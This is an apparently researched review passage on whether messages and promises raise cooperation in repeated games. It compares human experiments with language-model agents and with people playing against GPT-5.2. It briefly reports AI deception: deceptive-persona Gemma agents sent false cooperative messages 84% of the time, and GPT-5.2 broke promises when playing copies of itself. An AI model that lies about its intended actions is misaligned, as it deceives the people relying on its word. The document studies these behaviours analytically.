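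In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs can determine whether messages help. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) had 312 people play games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. The program reversed one action in eight at random. In some sessions, players had to send "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" with each action. The message always reached the partner unchanged, but the sender could lie.

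Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 4.

| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 33% | 44% |
| 3 points | 25% | 21% |

The rise in the first row is statistically significant, but the fall in the second is not. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation despite the errors when the benefit is larger, but not when it is smaller. With the smaller benefit, a player therefore has little reason to believe that a partner who defected meant to cooperate. When players saw a defection together with a cooperative message, the defection was accidental in only 8% of cases with the smaller benefit, compared with 24% with the larger one.

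The broader human record doesn't show that talk always helps more when interests are closer. Jin and colleagues measure how compatible the players' interests are with an index,

K = (R − P)/(T − S),

which is 0.4 in Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma. According to the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, communication multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 2.4 in their main model, and the multiplier shrinks as K rises. An increase in K from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces it by about a quarter. In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, K was 0.33 with the larger benefit and 0.2 with the smaller, so messages helped more at the higher value. Their players could only report a choice, though, while the studies in the meta-analysis also include open discussion.

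For models, the effect of messages also depends on the game, but less predictably. In the one-shot experiments with personas, messages did not consistently raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ten-round games of Lorè and colleagues, messages raised cooperation by similar amounts in all four games, including harmony. Reassurance about the partner can't explain the gain in harmony, because a player in that game should cooperate whatever the partner does.

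### One conversation or many

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018) describes the closest human counterpart to the repeated games between models. Its 458 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game and an 80% chance of another round after each one. Some pairs never talked, some chatted for two minutes before the first round, and others also chatted for 40 seconds before each later round.

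Each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. A player's points depended on their own choice and the signal produced by their partner's choice. The researchers varied what players could see. The table gives changes in cooperation in percentage points.

| What players saw | Gain from one chat over silence | Fall over 11 rounds after one chat | Fall over 11 rounds with a chat every round |
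|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real choice and both signals | 53 | 10 | 0 |
| Both signals only | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Only the signal of the partner's choice | 44 | 35 | Less than 1 |

A chat before every round raised average cooperation further in all three cases, by as much as 17 points when players saw only the two signals. When players could see real choices, this extra gain had disappeared by the seventh game. In the published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) conclude that one conversation is enough if players can observe each other perfectly, and that repeated conversation matters when they can't.

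Balliet found no significant difference between talking before a repeated dilemma and talking during it. This may be because players had few misunderstandings to clear up in later conversations, if most of the pooled experiments had no noise.

Before the first round, almost every pair of people discussed cooperating, but few discussed what to do after a defection. A false signal could therefore end their cooperation. In the last three games with two visible signals, people who had defected and seen a defection signal returned to cooperation 8% of the time without chat, 14% after one chat and 34% with a chat every round. The neutral Gemma agents of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, which also played with random errors, did so 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them.

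Talk helped players recover in both experiments, but the estimated size of the effect differed. The figure for human players, 34%, has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and the agents received their partner's messages a round late.

Differences in experience also make the human and model results hard to compare. The 53-point gain rose to 66 points in the last three games, after people had learned from earlier partners. Agents usually start each game with no memory of previous games, so they are more like people in their first game.

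In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found a similar advantage for repeated talk in groups of people who shared a common resource. One face-to-face discussion raised the group's earnings, and regular discussions raised them more. GovSim's agents also talk regularly, once a month, but Piatti and colleagues compared this only with no talk, so their result doesn't show whether one discussion would have been enough. They measured overuse of the resource, so their result can't be compared with the human gain in earnings either.

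When players can communicate, people and models may change their choices in opposite directions over repeated rounds of the stag hunt. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), joint stag choices became more common over repeated trials, but only when the students could talk. In El Mir and colleagues' groups of four models, stag choices became less common over five rounds even though the agents sent messages every round. The hunt was more likely to fail in those groups because all four agents had to choose stag.

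### Free conversation and fixed messages

Free conversation seems to help people cooperate more than a choice of fixed messages does. Arechar and colleagues cite a 2006 ten-round public goods experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which chat rooms worked almost as well as meeting face to face, while exchanging numbers had no effect. Dvorak and Fehrler cite two-stage games by Cooper and Kühn in which people cooperated more with free chat than with structured messages.

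Comparing the two noisy prisoner's dilemmas suggests the same thing. Fixed messages raised cooperation by at most 11 percentage points in Arechar and colleagues' games, while a single free chat raised it by at least 39 in Dvorak and Fehrler's. However, players in the first experiment saw each message only after both had acted, so it couldn't help them agree on what to do in that round. The two experiments also used different payoffs and error rates.

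Words don't have the same consistent advantage over numbers for language models as they do for human players. In Buscemi and colleagues' ten-round games, GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated more with words than with numbers, as human players do, but DeepSeek-V3's selfish pairs cooperated more with numbers. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, a single-word message was enough to increase cooperation.

### Why people keep promises

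Suppose Ben has promised to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and is sure that Ann will cooperate. He earns 3 points if he keeps his promise and 5 if he breaks it. If he keeps it, he must value something other than points at least as much as the 2 points he gives up.

One candidate is guilt at disappointing her. Let q be the probability that Ben thinks Ann assigns to his cooperating. He then thinks she expects 3q points, and she will get 0 if he defects. If each point of disappointment costs him g, he keeps his promise when

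3gq > 2.

With g = 1, he cooperates only if q is above 2/3. On this account, a promise works by raising q.

The other possible explanation is a preference for keeping one's word. In that case, breaking his own promise lowers Ben's utility by a fixed amount k, so he keeps it when k > 2, whatever Ann expects.

In 2006, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of promises in a trust game. One player decided whether to rely on another, who could then share the gain or keep it. Promises made people more likely to share, and people who thought their partner expected more of them shared more often. This fits the guilt explanation, but it doesn't rule out that people dislike breaking their word, because a promise both raises expectations and commits the speaker.

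In 2008, Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone or because they prefer to keep their word. He did this by switching some partners after the messages. Suppose Ben promises Ann that he will cooperate, and Carl makes the same promise to Dana. The experimenter then pairs Ben with Dana and tells Ben what Carl promised her, but Dana doesn't know that her partner has changed. She expects as much as Ann did, so guilt should make Ben treat her just as well. A preference for keeping his word would give him no reason to do so, because he never promised Dana anything. Vanberg found that people honoured their own promises more than those another player had made, which favours the second explanation.

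Expectations may still affect whether people keep their promises. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Ederer and Stremitzer as causal evidence that the expectations a promise creates make people more likely to keep it. It also cites a 2019 study in which commitments that people made only to themselves did not reliably raise cooperation, which suggests that someone else usually has to hear a promise for it to raise cooperation.

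Group discussion might also work by making people feel loyal to the group. Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested this in 1994 by varying how much one person's cooperation would help the group. Loyalty should matter less when cooperating does little good, while a promise should bind either way. Discussion increased cooperation in both cases, which favours promises as the explanation. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) also cites this work as evidence that discussion leads people to make commitments, which they then honour.

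When people meet in person, however, promises may account for less of the gain in cooperation than what they learn about each other. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 points. It attributes about 74% of this increase (41 points) to people judging how cooperative their partner was and acting on that judgement. The abstract of the published version also describes commitment as important but not the largest part. Language-model agents have only text to judge by, and the deceptive Gemma agents' messages carried almost no information about their next action.

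Vanberg's partner switch would be easy to repeat with models. An agent that kept only its own promises would be acting as if it valued its word, although it might just be staying consistent with text in its prompt. The experimenter could test for this second possibility by also showing the agent another player's promise labelled as the agent's own.

### Promises that someone asks for

Promises may mean less when people make them only because someone asked. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Zhang, Ji and colleagues in which requested promises had no significant effect on trust or promise-keeping, and about 41% of participants broke theirs.

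Casal and colleagues found a better result for compulsory promises in a five-player centipede game with 3,003 people. In turn, each player either takes, which ends the game, or passes to the next player. Player 1 gets 10 points for taking, player 2 gets 20, and so on up to 50 for player 5, while the other four get 5 each. If all five pass, everyone gets 30. Player 5 therefore does better by taking. Knowing this, player 4 should take first, and by the same reasoning player 1 should take immediately.

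Every player except player 1 could send the player before them one of two messages, "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". In one condition they had to send a message, in another they could stay silent, and in a third sending a message cost 5 points.

| Condition | Promised to pass | Promises to pass that were kept | All players who passed | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% | 7.2% |
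| Compulsory promise | 81% | 78% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Voluntary promise | 60% | 81% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Voluntary promise with a fee | 27% | 82% | 60% | 7.6% |

Only compulsory promises raised passing significantly above the silent baseline. Casal and colleagues attribute this to the number of promises made, since people kept them at similar rates in all three conditions. They do not report the 5-point gap in passing between compulsory and voluntary promises as significant, so it is less certain that requiring promises works better than allowing them.

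The rates of promise-keeping may also be too high. They cover only 450 of the 600 people in each condition who could send a message, so one of the four sending positions seems to be missing. If the missing position is that of the last player, who always gains by taking, the rates exclude the people with the clearest reason to break a promise.

The closest model experiment is *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where models broke about 57% of the announcements that Shi and colleagues assigned to them. People who had to send a message could still choose which one, and 19% openly promised to take. The models could not choose their announcements, so a model that planned to defect often had to break one. The difference between the models' 57% and the 22% for people therefore does not measure how much more honest people are.

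### Who breaks promises, and how

Arechar and colleagues' experiment and the one with Gemma agents can be compared more closely. Both used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random errors, and in both, players chose their action before or at the same time as their message. The human figures below are calculated from the published shares of honest and dishonest messages.

| Players | Cooperative messages that were false |
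|---|---|
| People, larger benefit from cooperation | About 33% |
| People, smaller benefit from cooperation | About 62% |
| Gemma, neutral persona | 1.1% |
| Gemma, deceptive persona | 84% |

The neutral agents were far more truthful than people, even though their instructions were to maximise their own payoff. This may be partly because their prompt repeated the chosen action just before they wrote the message. People also had to send one of two fixed messages, while an agent could write a message that made no claim about its action.

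When people lied, nearly all of them said they would cooperate and then defected. They announced defection and then cooperated in only 0.73% of decisions, whereas Llama-4-Maverick did so regularly in the diner's dilemma. A person who breaks an announcement is usually trying to gain at someone else's expense, but it is unsafe to infer the same about a model.

People became more willing to admit to defecting as a game went on, as did GPT-5.2 in the public goods game. People were honest about their first defection a little less than half the time, but about 60% of the time across all defections. In both cases, honesty rose without a matching rise in cooperation.

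### When players already cooperate without talk

Some models cooperate so much without messages that adding them could hardly increase cooperation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. Neither the models nor the people could send messages. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most models cooperated more than the people did in both settings.

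The table shows what would happen if messages multiplied the odds of cooperation by 2.3, the average effect of written messages among people.

| Players | Without messages | With messages (calculated) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, changing partners | 28.5% | 48% | 19 |
| People, fixed partner | 56.1% | 75% | 19 |
| Phi, fixed partner | 28% | 47% | 19 |
| Gemma, fixed partner | 93% | 97% | 4 |
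| Qwen, fixed partner | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A small gain for Gemma or Qwen would therefore not show that they respond to messages less than people do.

These high rates may not reflect a stable willingness to cooperate. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round here but less than half the time in Lorè and colleagues' silent prisoner's dilemma, which left messages far more room to raise cooperation. Gao and Raffo's prompt also told the models to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. In the setting with changing partners, an agent with a memory played against one without, whereas the human players had faced other people who remembered earlier rounds.

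Newer models can start out cooperating much less than people, since they almost never cooperated in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round game. The human baseline also depends on who played. Without communication, Arechar and colleagues' participants in Nottingham cooperated substantially less than people at Harvard had in an identical game.

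## Does talk work between a person and a language model?

People also cooperate more with a language model when they can talk to it first. Anwar and Georgalos tested this with 234 participants in laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham. Most of them played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, knowing their partner was an AI chatbot. These participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without talk, in 84% when they chatted with the model once, before the first round, and in 85% when they chatted before every round.

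Each participant played seven games, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another. GPT-5.2 started every game with no memory of earlier ones. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player 0. Participants received 8 pence for each point they earned in one randomly chosen game. In a fourth condition, participants played each other.

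| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

The silent games and the games between people took place in Birmingham, and the other two conditions in Lancaster. Comparing talk with silence, or the model with a person, therefore also means comparing two groups of students. The researchers expect this to make no difference, because the student populations are similar and the procedures were the same. The change of laboratory probably can't explain a gap as large as 35 points, but it could affect the smaller gap between partners.

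### What people could learn from the model's messages

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 98–100% of the games without chat, so chat could hardly raise that rate. Across the seven games, 50–65% of the people cooperated in the first round without chat, compared with 85–93% when they chatted before every round.

Whether cooperating pays depends on the partner's rule. The table shows how many points a participant can expect over a whole game.

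| Partner's rule | Cooperate until the partner defects | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 185 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 105 |
| Always defects | 68 | 85 |

A person who can't talk to the model might defect because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to keep cooperating whatever they do. Both expectations would usually have been wrong, because GPT-5.2 mostly played something like tit-for-tat in the silent games. When it could chat before the game, it stated a rule for its future play in 98% of chats and threatened to punish defection in 96%. Anyone who believed such a message no longer had either reason to defect. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask people what they expected, so we can't tell from the experiment which belief changed.

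People learned to cooperate more by playing. In the silent condition, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

### A model or a person as partner

With a chat before every round, both players cooperated 14 percentage points more often when the partner was GPT-5.2 than when it was a person. Much of that gap comes from the model's play. GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 98% of the rounds in which the participant cooperated, compared with about 90% for human partners. The participants' cooperation rate differed by only 8 points between the two kinds of partner, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051), and by 3 points in the last three games.

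A March 2026 version of the paper inferred that people don't come to trust an AI as they trust each other. The researchers had not yet run their own games between people, so they used Dvorak and Fehrler's data for comparison. In that data, cooperation between people became almost complete, while cooperation with GPT-5.2 levelled off at about 82%. The researchers later ran their own games between people and found that cooperation with the model was no lower than with a person.

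### Which rules people seemed to follow

To estimate people's strategies, the researchers listed six rules and assumed that each participant followed one of them with occasional errors. They then calculated which mix of rules would make the observed choices most likely.

| Rule | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
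| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Permanent retaliation | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Repeat an action that did well, otherwise switch | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

When people chatted before every round, their most common rule was tit-for-tat against another person and unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos overstate this result when they say that people reciprocate with people but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. More than half of the participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round seem to have followed a rule that includes defecting in some situations. The difference in unconditional cooperation also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062), although the difference in tit-for-tat is clear.

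The estimates are also uncertain. Every rule except "always defect" calls for cooperation until somebody defects, so only rounds after a defection distinguish the other five. When people chatted with GPT-5.2, about 16% of rounds came after a defection. The near disappearance of constant defection is much more certain than the mix of rules that replaced it.

### Promises and threats

The researchers coded the messages in four steps:

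1. They wrote a codebook with twelve kinds of content, such as a promise, a threat or talk about payoffs, and nine labels for the strategy a speaker stated.
2. Each of them separately coded what 386 speakers wrote in 200 chats, and they then settled their disagreements.
3. They built a program that looks for particular wordings, using half of these chats to develop it and the other half to test it. A threat to defect "from then on", for example, counts as permanent retaliation.
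4. They ran the program on all 3,604 contributions, where a contribution is everything one speaker wrote in one chat.

In the test, the program matched the strategy label that the two researchers had settled on together in 87% of cases, while the researchers had agreed with each other in 77%. This comparison slightly favors the program, because jointly settled labels contain fewer errors than either person's first attempt.

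Anwar and Georgalos report that speakers kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish, and conclude that threats are largely bluff. However, these figures combine people's messages with GPT-5.2's, and the model wrote about 95% of the conditional promises in one condition and nearly all the promises and threats in the other. The figures therefore mostly reflect the model's reliability and are weak evidence of whether people keep promises to a machine.

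The 50% may not measure bluffing either. It covers 108 cases in which the speaker wrote a threat just after its partner defected, and the program checked whether the speaker defected in the next round. But such a threat may be about the partner's next defection. If GPT-5.2 threatened to punish a second defection and then cooperated, the program would count the threat as not carried out, though GPT-5.2 had no reason to act on it yet.

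The published counts imply that people in the condition with one chat cooperated in the first round after at least 83% of their commitments. They made about 190 of the 665 commitments, and only about 32 of the 665 speakers then defected in that round. The 83% assumes that all 32 were people. In the games between people, participants cooperated 85% of the time after making a commitment and 78% of the time otherwise, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

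People wrote differently to each other than to the model. Half of the contributions between people were two words or shorter, and the program found no threats in them. With GPT-5.2, people asked more about strategy and talked more about payoffs. The researchers suggest that people may have been responding to the model's long strategic messages, in which case the difference would reflect style more than reasoning.

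People may also trust a promise less if an AI wrote it. According to Anwar and Georgalos, *Trust in Times of AI*, by Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), found that people used AI-generated promises more often but believed each one less, while overall trust and efficiency stayed about the same as with human communication. The two effects can cancel out. In a hypothetical example, if 50% of senders make a promise and 60% of receivers believe it, 30% of pairs have a promise that is believed. The share is also 30% if 75% of senders use an AI-written promise and 40% of receivers believe it.

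### Why further chats added so little

Dvorak and Fehrler found that repeated chats between people raised cooperation by about 11 points more than a single chat did, but their players also had to cope with random errors. With GPT-5.2, repeated chats raised cooperation by 0.6 points more than a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos explain that the model opened with cooperation and rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation for later chats to restore.

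When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first, in 82% of breakdowns after a single chat and 95% with repeated chats. Talk may have helped pairs recover. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, and the punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average. With a chat before every round, it lasted 0.85 rounds on average. But cooperation broke down in 32% of the games with repeated chats, compared with 27% of those with one, so the extra chats did not prevent defections.

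A less cooperative partner could change the result, even if it were the same model. GPT-5.2 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, and it usually broke its promises when it played with copies of itself in Shi and colleagues' diner's dilemma. A person who trusted such a partner would lose points by talking to it. Later conversations might then matter more, either because they help to restore cooperation or because people stop believing what the model writes.

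### Scripted messages from a learning algorithm

A machine can benefit from talk without fluent language. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues built a learning algorithm called S# ("S sharp") that sends and reads messages from a fixed set. S# has a library of strategies and a target for its average score. It sets aside strategies that can't reach the target, then gives priority to those that fit its partner's latest proposal. The strategy it picks also determines its messages, which include proposals, threats, praise and forgiveness.

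In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other repeated games with each other and with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. A later paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them.

Like GPT-5.2, S# usually does what it says, because its messages come from the strategy it is about to follow. Many of the people broke their verbal commitments. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# programs if the people had kept their word and kept cooperating once cooperation was established.

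The volunteers didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program, and many couldn't tell. The study therefore shows that a machine can use cheap talk effectively, but not how people respond to a partner they know is a machine.

### Does talk remove the machine penalty?

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found it in nine experiments. People expected the AI to cooperate and were keen to exploit it, so the researchers concluded that mistrust was not the cause. Karpus and colleagues (2025) found the penalty in the United States but not in Japan. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that it extends to language models, with people cooperating less when ChatGPT made their partner's decision.

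In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played a single prisoner's dilemma against either a person or a language model, and half of them could communicate with their partner. Talk raised the likelihood of cooperation by 88% with both kinds of partner. If this refers to the odds, a 50% chance of cooperating without talk would rise to about 65% with it. If people defect because they want to exploit the model, its promise to cooperate shouldn't have helped much in a one-shot game, since it would only confirm that the model can be exploited. People still cooperated roughly 10 to 15 percentage points less with the model than with a person.

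Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that the gap depended on the model's persona. Their 1,152 participants, mostly students in China, played ten one-shot games, each with a new partner. Before each game, the two players sent each other two messages. Some participants played with people and others with GPT-4 agents that had a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The fair persona balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

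When people knew they were playing with machines, they cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less with the other two kinds. The cooperative agents consistently kept their promises and still got less cooperation than human partners. All three kinds of agent often agreed with their partners during the chat to cooperate, so agreement alone was not enough to bring cooperation up to the level between people. The study had no condition without chat, so it doesn't measure how much the messages helped.

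The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. But the researchers fitted one curve to all three personas, which also differed in what they wrote and how they played, so the result doesn't show that a broken promise makes people more cooperative.

Talk has a better chance of working in repeated games, because a machine can threaten to stop cooperating. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) found that, in six-round games, people were more likely to commit to cooperation and to cooperate with a cooperative AI than with human partners or an uncooperative AI. Anwar and Georgalos likewise found no penalty when people could chat with GPT-5.2, and they conclude that communication removes the penalty. But they had no silent games between people, so they can't show that there was a penalty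 without communication. People in Dvorak and Fehrler's silent games cooperated 26% of the time, well below the 49% with GPT-5.2, though random errors in Dvorak and Fehrler's games made cooperation riskier.
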